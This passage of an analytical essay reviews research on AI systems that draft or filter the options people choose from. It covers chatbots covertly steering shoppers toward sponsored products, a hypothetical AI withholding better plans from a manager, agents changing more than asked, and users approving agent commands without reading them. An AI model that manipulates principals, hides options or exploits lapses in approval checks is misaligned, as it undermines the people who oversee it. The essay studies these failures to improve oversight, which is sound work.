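If only the default gets worse, she loses nothing, because she can still threaten to rewrite the draft. If only rewriting gets harder, the outcome moves by 5 units. If both happen, it moves by 35. The same people often provide both protections, so a department that loses its planners is likely to lose both protections at once.

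The loss also depends on how biased the system's drafts are. If they are biased only as far as 55, the manager gets 55 in all four cases. Small biases like many of those in *Value Leakage* would therefore do limited harm, even in a department whose staff no longer knew how to plan.

In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview published by the American research organization RAND, the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux names lost skills as one reason people might be unable to take back control from AI systems. He doesn't offer measurements, and how fast a real department's default would fall is an open question.

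### Measuring who can decide

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026), the mathematician Alvin Moon and Boudreaux propose a way to track such losses in groups. They build on the idea of a *decisive coalition*, a group whose members can settle a choice if they agree, whatever everyone else wants. On a three-person board that decides by majority vote, any two directors form a decisive coalition. The coalition is also *minimal*, because it would no longer be decisive if either director left it.

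They suggest measuring how decisive coalitions are distributed, how many members the minimal ones have, and who those members are. They also describe three ways AI can reduce human control. Organizations can remove people from decisions or give AI systems a share of the decision-making power. If an AI system replaced one of the three directors, for instance, two of the three minimal coalitions would include it. AI systems can also gain *agenda control* by shaping which alternatives reach the people who decide. The process ends when a single minimal coalition can settle every choice.

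Agenda control is the hardest of these to measure by counting coalitions, because the result depends on whether the analyst considers options that never reached the board. Suppose an AI system drafts proposals for the board, and the directors can only accept or refuse them. Any two directors can settle the choice between a proposal and the default, so the board appears to be fully in control. But two directors who want an outcome of 50 cannot get it unless the system proposes it. If the analyst counts every feasible outcome, each coalition that can replace the default includes the system.

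Moon and Boudreaux recommend testing AI systems for their effects on who decides and which alternatives people see, and tracking those effects over time. They also want policymakers to consider minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes decisions. Perhaps their most useful recommendation for the study of agenda setters is that organizations should check whether they could restore human decision-making. A department that drafted one plan a year without its AI system would learn how good its default is, meaning the plan it could produce if it rejected the system's draft.

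In the interview, Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations. A low rate is as hard to interpret as an unused veto. He also says he tries to write down his own ideas before he asks a model anything. A manager who did this would have a record of her ideal point to compare with the plan she approved.

### When the principal is an AI agent

Sometimes the principal is itself an AI agent, such as one that shops for a customer. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which AI agents bought meals and building work from other AI agents that represented businesses. Each buyer had to find the lowest-priced business that met all of its customer's requirements.

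A business's position in the search results had little effect on the strongest models' choices. When three identical businesses differed only in position, these models chose each about equally often. The order in which proposals arrived mattered far more. Buyers accepted the first proposal in 60% to 100% of cases, and replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage over slower rivals. In some tests, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first proposal every time.

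This removes most of the protection that a rival setter normally provides. A second business may offer exactly what the customer wants, but the offer is useless if the buyer has already paid someone else. A business in such a market gains more by replying quickly than by improving its proposal.

Longer lists didn't help these buyers either. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 (using minimal reasoning) and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many the search returned. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the decline came partly from their own design choices and need not happen in every market of this kind.

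Newer models seem to compare options well when they see them all at once. In PriceBench, only five of the 28 models chose the first hotel almost regardless of its attributes, doing so in 88% to 100% of cases. All five were fairly small, including Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B. The bookings of GPT-5.4, which came out after the marketplace experiments, depended strongly on price and quality. But Kireyev presented all the hotels together, so his results don't show whether a newer agent would wait for a second proposal after receiving an acceptable first one.

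*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) also reports a milder preference for the first option. AI shoppers chose the first product they saw in 56% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% when the sellers' marketing cues had little effect. The study includes older models such as GPT-4o, so its results may not hold for the latest ones.

*CAVEAT* (2026) describes a test that could separate these effects. Agents in its simulated marketplaces receive only true information, but researchers can change the order, labels and timing of that information, or preselect an option. They can turn on each technique separately to see which ones an agent fails to resist.

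### Reasons to expect less power

A system whose drafts aim at what the principal wants only saves her the work of drafting. Banchio makes a similar point about conversations in an article for Bocconi, his university. He writes that the questions that mislead a user when the assistant's interests differ from hers are very effective at helping her when their interests coincide. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) tested the effect of advice by having a chatbot promote one of two funds. Promoting the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by more than 20 percentage points, while promoting the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30.

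Some leanings are also easier to remove from a model than from a person. In another *Value Leakage* test, coding agents had to pick the best of four answers. The same model wrote all four, but the file labelled them as the work of different models, and the agents favoured some labels over others. Telling the agents to load only the data needed for a fair assessment removed the bias in Claude Code but not in OpenAI's Codex. Telling them to load only the questions and answers removed it in both, because the agents then didn't load the labels, but the user had to suspect that the labels were the problem.

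A manager can also replace a model much more easily than Oregon's voters could replace a school board. Kireyev found differences between models, so a new one will probably lean differently. Whether the new model protects her depends on which way it leans, as with any rival setter. She can find out which way each model leans by giving several models the same past decisions and comparing their plans with what she wanted. This is harder with people, who may remember the decisions and realize that she is testing them.

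It is also easy to ask for more options, since a model can write ten plans in a minute, whereas a team head might resent having to. A longer list gives the person choosing little protection against a setter that knows her ranking and pads the list with plans she will reject. But neither *Value Leakage* nor PriceBench shows a model doing this. They show tendencies to favour certain answers, and if a model has only such a tendency, ten plans may well include one close to her ideal.

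She can protect herself better by describing the plan she wants to see. If she asks for a plan with six hires and the strongest argument against it, the system has much less room to choose than if she asks for any ten plans. Obama got the hybrid plan for Afghanistan in much the same way, but only because he had already heard about it.

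## Experiments on people choosing from options an AI selected

A model's leanings change an outcome only if people accept its selection. Researchers have tested whether they do by letting software limit people's options, or by varying the make-up of a list and recording what people picked. The most direct test of narrowing the options uses software designed to achieve the same goal as the person choosing.

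### Removing low-scoring options

In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played a game about a forest fire. The forest is a grid of 100 tiles, some of them burning. Each turn, the player puts out one burning tile, and the other fires may spread to adjacent healthy tiles. A fire that the player doesn't put out dies after three turns. The score is the number of healthy tiles left when no fires remain.

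An AI agent, which had learned the game by playing 150,000 practice games, decides which burning tiles the player may pick. The rule has four steps:

1. For each burning tile, the agent estimates how much more forest will burn if the player picks that tile now and the rest of the game goes as well as possible.
2. The system rescales these estimates so that the best tile scores 1 and the worst scores 0.
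3. It adds a small random bonus to every score except the best one.
4. The player may pick the best tile and any other tile whose score is now within a fixed margin of 1.

With invented numbers for five burning tiles, the margin has the following effect:

| Tile | Expected further losses | Score | Margin 0 | Margin 0.1 | Margin 0.3 | Margin 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 tiles | 1.00 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
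| B | 21 tiles | 0.95 | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C | 24 tiles | 0.80 | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| D | 32 tiles | 0.40 | – | – | – | Yes |
| E | 40 tiles | 0.00 | – | – | – | Yes |

The player has no choice at a margin of zero and can choose any option at a margin of 1. The random bonus averages less than 0.01, so it matters only near the cut-off. At a margin of 0.1, a tile with a score of 0.895 would be available about 62% of the time. Because the bonus makes players' average results change gradually with the margin, a search procedure can discard whole ranges of margins that do clearly worse and find the best one with fewer games.

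The number of options depends on both the margin and how the scores are spread. Because the system rescales the estimates every turn, a player can be left with only one option even when little is at stake. If the five tiles led to losses of 20.0, 20.2, 20.4, 20.6 and 20.8, their scores would be 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, and a margin of 0.1 would leave only the first tile.

Players did best with a margin of about 0.08 to 0.12, which limited them to tiles whose scores were within roughly a tenth of the score range from the best. Straitouri and colleagues do not report how many tiles this left on average. With the best margin, players lost 29.65% less forest than people who could pick any burning tile, and 2.31% less than the agent did alone. If people choosing freely lost 50 tiles, the agent would lose 36, and people with narrowed options would lose about 35.

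Nearly all the improvement therefore comes from preventing moves the agent rates as poor, and letting the agent play alone would have achieved almost as much. The remaining 2.31% may be slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the best margin using the same games they used to measure the gain. Still, this remainder suggests that people can correct some of the agent's misjudgements when it rates several moves as nearly equal. Straitouri and colleagues hope that narrowing the options will also help where the person has information the system lacks, such as what a patient has told a doctor. They acknowledge that one toy game cannot show this.

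The experiment supports letting an AI narrow a person's options only when the AI scores them by that person's own goal. Straitouri and colleagues trained the agent to save as many tiles as possible because that was also the players' aim. Unlike the manager, the players could see the options they were not allowed to pick.

Whether the margin serves the players depends on who sets it and by what measure. A margin of zero gives the agent's result and a margin of 1 gives the person's, so the best margin cannot do worse on average than either. This would hold even for an agent with the wrong goal, if somebody chose the margin by how well the players achieved their own goal. If the agent's selections hurt them, the best margin would be 1. But if the agent's owner chose the margin to serve the owner's goal, it would probably be close to zero.

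### How few options still feel like a choice

*Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), an earlier experiment, examined how people are affected when an AI narrows their options. Its 274 participants oversaw a delivery drone in ten short videos. Each video ended in an emergency, such as strong wind or a low battery, and participants had seven seconds to choose an action. They always saw six actions, but a simulated AI greyed out up to five of them, leaving one, two, four or six available. In the nine rounds that counted towards accuracy, only one action could save the drone, and it was always available.

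People with one available action saved more drones and decided faster, but this is weak evidence about their judgement because their only possible mistake was running out of time. More surprisingly, people with two available actions were not significantly more accurate overall than people with six. Their advantage of about 15 percentage points in the first round had disappeared by the ninth.

The choice of wrong answers probably explains part of this, because which options a system removes can matter more than how many it removes. Faas and colleagues filled the smaller sets with the wrong actions that people had picked most often in a previous study. People with two options therefore had to choose between the right action and a tempting mistake, while the AI had greyed out actions that few would have picked anyway. In the fire game, by contrast, the agent removed poor moves however tempting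 they were.

People with only one available action felt less autonomous than everyone else. On a seven-point scale, the gap between them and people with six actions grew from about 0.45 points after the first round to 0.88 after the ninth. They also found the work less meaningful than people with two or six actions did.

Having two actions to choose from prevented most of this loss. People with two actions did not feel significantly less free than people with six, even though the AI had removed four of the six actions. Feeling free to choose is therefore weak evidence that nobody has narrowed the options.

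Among people with at least two available actions, those who felt more autonomous also chose more accurately, by about five percentage points for each point on the autonomy scale. Faas and colleagues take this as a reason to protect autonomy when designing such systems. But the causation may be reversed, since someone who knows the right action and finds it available has little reason to feel restricted.

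### The pull of the middle

In the theory of shortlists, an option that the principal doesn't pick has no effect on how she ranks the others. Chen and Jiao (2026), in *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations*, tested whether the make-up of a set affects people's choices. They showed 50 people sets of eight posters and asked which poster in each set they liked most. The posters ranged in style from sparse to busy. High-variance sets covered the whole range, while low-variance sets contained only posters near the middle.

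Participants picked one of the two central posters in 56% of the high-variance sets and 34% of the low-variance sets. Random choice would have produced 25% in both. Chen and Jiao conclude that offering more varied designs may push people towards the middle. They made the posters by hand to control the variety, so the experiment tests a way that image generators present options, but not the images they produce.

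The comparison between the low-variance and high-variance sets is weak because Chen and Jiao counted only two of the four posters at the centre of the range in each low-variance set as central choices. If people chose all four equally often, they picked a central poster about 68% of the time, more often than in the high-variance sets. The 56% figure for the high-variance sets is easier to interpret because those sets contained only two central posters.

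Even that figure could mean either that people are drawn to the middle of whatever set they see or that they like moderately busy posters. A researcher could tell these explanations apart by showing the same poster in the middle of one set and at the edge of another.

If people are drawn to the middle, a setter has another way to steer them. A manager who wants six hires and is offered eight, ten or twelve should pick eight, but she might settle on ten because it looks moderate. The officials who reportedly padded Trump's list of options with the killing of Soleimani would have been relying on a similar effect.

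### Candidate lists that lean

Hiring data can show whether an AI's selections lean in a direction the employer may not want. At Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, an AI system recommends 100 candidates to recruiters for each vacancy. Recruiters can contact people on this list, search a database of more than 180,000 CVs themselves, or both. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies to see whether men and women were equally likely to be selected. Kaya works for Jobindex.

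Their measure is a woman's chance of selection divided by a man's, so a ratio of 0.7 means that women were 30% less likely to be selected:

| Group of candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Vacancies where the recruiter used the AI's list | |
| The AI's top recommendations | 0.71 |
| People the recruiter contacted from the list | 0.79 |
| People the recruiter then found by searching | 0.88 |
| Everyone the recruiter contacted | 0.85 |
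| Vacancies where the recruiter ignored the list | |
| Everyone the recruiter contacted | 0.81 |

The first row covers the AI's top recommendations, limited to the number of people the recruiter actually contacted, so it shows what would have happened if the AI had made the choice. Recruiters who chose from the list offset part of its imbalance, and their own searches reduced the imbalance further. They could do this because the list had 100 names, while a recruiter typically contacted about 20 people, and because the right to search worked like a right to amend.

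Kaya and Bogers suggest that looking at the recommendations first makes the later search fairer. But the recruiters chose when to use the list, partly based on how hard a vacancy seemed and its industry, so the two groups of vacancies may differ in other ways. Recruiters may also have already contacted the best-matched men from the list, leaving relatively more women for the search to find. The search results did not show names, photos or gender, which makes it harder to know why the recruiters' choices were more balanced. The ratio also compares all available CVs, so it partly reflects differences in the occupations that men and women work in.

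People corrected much less in a laboratory experiment. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to select candidates with help from a simulated AI. According to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, the applicants were equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men. In some conditions the AI recommended for or against them purely by race. It did not remove anybody, so participants could still choose the applicants it recommended against.

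Wilson and Caliskan (2025) report in *AI’s threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* that when the AI favoured white candidates for high-status jobs, participants chose mostly white candidates 90.4% of the time, and when it favoured non-white candidates, they chose mostly non-white candidates 90.7% of the time. Without an AI, the two outcomes were about equally common. HRD adds that the roughly 90% figures apply to severe bias, but that participants also followed moderate bias.

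These results show how far a recommendation can move someone who has little reason to prefer one option to another. The candidates were equally qualified, so following the AI did not lower the quality of the people participants hired. A recruiter who thought the AI had marked down the best applicant might resist more, although Wilson and colleagues find that an AI can sway people in some circumstances even when they consider its recommendations poor.

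### Lower standards and costly corrections

A recommendation may also lower the standard a proposal has to meet. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some received a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, while others received only tools for exploring the evidence. People who saw a recommendation needed less evidence before saying the theme was present, though they were about as accurate overall as people without AI.

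People who explored the evidence without a recommendation kept roughly the same standard as people without AI. They took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation. Participants who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones but did not demand more evidence. A principal who relies on a minimum standard to control a hidden search may therefore apply it less strictly to a plan that comes with a recommendation.

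The effort needed to correct a draft also affects what people accept. In Beck, Eckman and colleagues' *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. When they had to supply the right figure for every error they flagged, they accepted more wrong figures. A setter exploits this behaviour if a proposal is hard to rewrite. Paying people for accuracy had no consistent effect, but people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors.

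### Selling somebody else's books

Unlike the recruiters' AI, a shopping assistant may be designed to benefit someone else at the user's expense. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people pick an eBook, which they could keep or exchange for a dollar. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models of the time.

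| How the system promoted sponsored books | People who picked one | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, listed first with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot, actively recommended | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, but told to hide the persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

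The last column counts people who noticed no bias as having zero accuracy. About 20% of people would have picked a sponsored book by chance. Listing sponsored books first in the chat raised the share by about seven points, and active persuasion raised it by about 41. In this experiment, what the chatbot said about the options mattered far more than their order. The chatbot could not leave the other books out, which is a more powerful method.

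Readers did not obviously end up with books they disliked. The share who kept their book instead of taking the dollar did not differ significantly between the groups. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, that share fell by about five percentage points among people whom the chatbot had tried to persuade. The sponsored books were chosen at random, however, so they were on average no worse than the others. A seller with a reason to promote its least suitable products could do more harm. The choice between a book and a dollar is also a crude measure of how far a reader's book was from their favourite.

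### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested an AI with a different goal from the person choosing, information about how that person ranks the options, and control over which options the person sees. The chatbots that promoted books had a different goal, but they had only the information shoppers gave them. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) studies a shopping agent that steers users through the questions it chooses to ask, but its data are synthetic, and it cautions that simulated users are generally not reliable stand-ins for people.

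Such an experiment would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could ask people to rank ten prizes and later let them choose one to keep. One group would choose from three prizes selected by an AI that knew each person's ranking and whose goal ranked the prizes in the opposite order. A second group would choose from three prizes drawn at random, and a third would choose from all ten.

If people pick their favourite of the prizes they see, those in the third group will get their first choice, those in the second will get a prize they rank 2.75 on average, and those in the first will get their eighth choice. Differences that large would show up even in a small sample. If half of each group could refuse the list and take a known default, the experiment would also show how much a veto helps, and whether people who dislike all three prizes suspect that something better is missing.

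## Records of what users approve in deployed AI systems

Some AI systems already ask people for approval dozens of times a day, and their developers keep records of the answers. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. Until August 2026, it asked permission before such steps by default. The agent proposes a command to the user, who is the principal, and the command doesn't run if she refuses.

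Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a piece of work. A plan describes what the agent intends to do, so users can compare it with what they want. A command is one small step, and Anthropic notes that most commands are probably safe and routine. Users also lose little by rejecting a plan if the agent can quickly write another, so many of these rejections may be requests for a better draft rather than decisions to go without a plan.

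The 97% approval rate covers only the requests that users still see. In June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approved some commands in advance. Many of these rules let the agent run any Python program, which is nearly the same as approving everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests. An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported an approval rate of 93%. The increase to 97% doesn't prove that users became more trusting, because the mix of users and requests may have changed.

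OpenAI has seen similar habits among users of its coding agent, Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that a sizable minority of users inside the company let Codex run every command that begins with "python", and that some people approve commands without fully understanding them. By April 2026, most use of the Codex desktop app within OpenAI, measured by text processed, ran in a mode where a second AI agent answers permission requests for the user.

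### Whether anyone reads the request

Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study to find out how many dangerous commands people catch. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

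Anthropic published these figures when it made automated approval the default, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. The testers were not working on their own projects and had no files to lose. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Fatigue could explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but the testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

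Developers describe similar behaviour in their own work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents. It found that 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help, since 70% of developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after the study adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern.

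Some approval requests are hard to judge even for a careful reader. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 31 of them, part of the problem was that the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. The user is then like Lupia's busy voters. Users who approve anyway may trust the agent or just want to get on with their work.

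A principal could instead write her rules in advance, as she must with the threshold for a hidden search. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared such rules with approval of each action and with automated review. According to the summary in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work, and the rules they wrote blocked fewer unwanted actions than either alternative. In most cases where the agent overstepped, a person had explicitly approved the action. A rule can send a decision back to the user when it comes up, and her protection then depends on how carefully she considers it.

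### What a high approval rate can mean

Suppose the manager approves 97 of 100 hiring plans that an AI system drafts for her. As in the setter model, the plans may match what she wants or be as large as she will accept. She may also be approving them without reading them.

The approval rate doesn't show how many requests are bad. If users refused every bad request and no good ones, a 3% refusal rate would mean that 3% of requests were bad. If they caught only 13.6% of the bad ones, as the testers did, and still refused no good ones, the same rate would mean that about 22% were bad. Neither figure is an estimate for Claude Code, but both are consistent with users approving 97% of requests.

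Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, warn against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, because approvals may reflect fatigue. If the manager's system learns from plans she approved without reading, it may give her more plans like them. Salerno and colleagues also recommend that tools let users distinguish between refusing one action and refusing a whole approach. If a manager turns down a plan for ten hires without saying why, the drafter can't tell whether she wants six hires or wants to stop hiring and buy software.

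### Measurements that could separate the explanations

A blind comparison would reveal more. The manager could occasionally choose between the AI's options and independently drawn ones without knowing which are which. For simplicity, suppose each set contains one plan. She wants six hires, the default is zero, and the independent plan is equally likely to include any number of hires from 1 to 12. If two plans are equally good for her, she is equally likely to pick either.

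| What is happening | Approval rate | AI's plan chosen in blind pairs | Same plan chosen when the order is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI proposes 6 hires and she reads the plans | 97% | 96% | Always |
| The AI proposes 12 hires and she reads the plans | 97% | 4% | Always |
| She doesn't read and takes whichever plan comes first | 97% | 50% | Never |

(The last column leaves out pairs of identical plans.)

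The blind choices also show smaller amounts of setter power. She picks the AI's plan a third of the time if it proposes ten hires, and exactly half the time if it proposes nine. She would also pick it half the time if she didn't read the plans, so she should see some pairs again in reverse order.

The comparison depends on the quality of the independent plans. If they all include 10 to 12 hires, an AI that proposes 10 will look excellent. If they come from the same model as the AI being tested, they may share its leaning. The manager may also read more carefully than usual because she has been asked to compare two plans. To test her everyday attention, somebody could occasionally slip in a plan that no attentive reader would approve, as Anthropic's vendor did with the dangerous command.

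The organization could also keep the plans that the system discards and show her a sample of them. Suppose the system drafts all twelve plans and submits only the one for ten hires. If an auditor draws three of the other eleven at random, there is a 98% chance that at least one is closer to her ideal. A few such checks would show that the system withheld better plans. But if the system drafted only the plans for 10, 11 and 12 hires, the checks would find nothing wrong, because both discarded plans are further from her ideal. The blind comparison would still expose the problem, because the independent plan can be for six hires.

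Few developers keep even simpler records. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, only 20% of developers said they logged or audited what their agents did, and such a log may leave out actions an agent considered and dropped.

The easiest thing to measure is how often the manager adds her own option and then chooses it. If she does so in 30 decisions out of 100, she is clearly reading the drafts, and they often miss what she wants. A count near zero is harder to interpret, since she may be satisfied, inattentive or too busy to write a plan. Writing down her own number first, as Boudreaux does with his ideas, would help show which of these is true.

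### Who makes which decisions

Published usage data don't include any of these tests, but some cover more than approval rates. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a model read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, listed the meaningful decisions in each, and judged whether the user or Claude had made them. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and which approach to take, but only about 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work, such as which files to change.

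These shares suggest that someone who approves every command may still be in charge of the project, but they can overstate her control if Claude drew up the options. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the most common reason Claude Code stopped on its own was to offer the user a choice between approaches it had proposed (35% of such stops). Requests for approval or confirmation accounted for 11%. If the user picks one of two approaches, the decision may be counted as hers even though she never saw a third. It would be more useful to know how often users reject every approach offered and suggest another.

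The same study found that people supervise the agent differently as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved all actions in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 did so in more than 40%. Yet interruptions rose from 5% of the agent's turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. Some experienced users have apparently stopped checking each action and now watch the work and interrupt when it goes wrong. They may also interrupt more because the agent gets further without a check.

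Users can amend a proposal by interrupting the agent after it has started carrying it out. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they stepped in, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 51% said it had changed more than they asked for. A user can correct such mistakes only if she notices them and can still undo the changes.

### Officials who ask chatbots for options

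Government use of chatbots is much harder to examine, because officials rarely publish what they asked or received. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy organization in Germany and Switzerland, collected the available evidence in *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*

Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, told *Die Zeit* that he often uses AI chatbots for one or two hours a day. He gives the chatbot his unsorted thoughts, asks it to organize them and add two or three ideas, thinks about the result, and tries again, usually four or five times. Yet when AlgorithmWatch filed a freedom-of-information request, his ministry said he had not used chatbots in his capacity as minister.

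Wildberger's method gives him some protection against a drafter's leanings, because he starts with his own ideas and can revise the result. But the chatbot still selects ideas to add and arranges his. Chancellor Friedrich Merz said he had tried an AI tool on a pension law his government had decided on and was astonished by what it offered, "even down to specific wording". He didn't name the tool, and his remark doesn't show whether any of that wording entered the bill.

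In the summer of 2025, more than 6,000 people were using Redbox, the British government's own chatbot, and they sent it 30,000 messages a week. These figures measure how much officials used the tool, not how much it influenced their proposals. By October the government was winding it down in favour of commercial products. *New Scientist* obtained seven questions that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had put to ChatGPT, including one about why small and medium-sized businesses were slow to adopt AI. The government rejected later requests for wider sets of prompts as "vexatious".

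One suspected case concerns the tariffs that the Trump administration announced in April 2025. Observers worked out a formula that would produce many of the tariff rates, and found that several chatbots suggested the same formula when asked how to solve trade deficits. AlgorithmWatch calls the case "admittedly unprovable". The formula is simple enough that an official could have thought of it without help, and the match doesn't show that anyone in the administration had asked a chatbot.

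AlgorithmWatch also ran small tests with prompts of the kind that officials might write. One prompt contained emails in which the offices of a centre-left and a centre-right German politician each asked what the evidence on AI regulation most strongly supports. The model told the centre-left office that the evidence favoured strong regulation and the centre-right office that it favoured caution, both with medium confidence. AlgorithmWatch attributes the reversal to the change of politician, but the offices also expressed opposite worries about regulation, and the model may have responded to those instead. The reversal did not occur in every test.

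If a politician asks what the evidence supports and receives a draft that agrees with her, she would probably approve it. By the usual measure, the drafter would have no setter power, because the outcome would be what she already wanted. But a different answer might have changed what she wanted. A record of approvals would not show this, and neither would a blind comparison if she preferred the draft that confirmed her view.

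### Which decisions people want to keep

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults with experience of AI how much of a task they would hand over if an AI system could do all of it. Each person rated one task from each of nine areas of life. Across all tasks, 15% of answers were "the entire amount" and 16% were "none". People were most protective of mental health and emotional support, where 31.8% of answers were "none", compared with 10.4% for travel.

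Respondents who wanted at least some help also described how the AI should work. One wanted it to find suitable appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Wheeler and colleagues see a general preference for letting AI do much of the work while a person keeps control. But only 8.8% of the answers they could classify explicitly asked for review, approval, choice or the final say. Others may have taken the final say for granted, since the question was about how the AI should do the task.

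Someone who keeps only the final approval has a veto but no control over the options. That matters little when the system books an appointment, because she knows when she is free and can ask for another time. It matters more when she is choosing insurance and doesn't know which policies the system left out. She would do better to decide how to search and what to compare, even if she leaves the final purchase to the system.

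The tasks people say they want to keep for themselves may also differ from the ones they actually keep. In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) had 73 students carry out 16 tasks on a website, and gave 50 of them an AI assistant. These 50 were not significantly less likely to use it for deleting records than for looking them up. Differences between students accounted for about half of the variation in how much they used it. However, mistakes had no consequences for the students, and half of the 50 were told to use the assistant as much as possible, which may have created some of the differences between them.

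Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern among working developers. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much independence they gave their agents, compared with only 2.1% for differences between kinds of work. Developers of safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone or disrupt operations, reported approving requests without close review more often than other developers did for six of the seven types of action in the survey.
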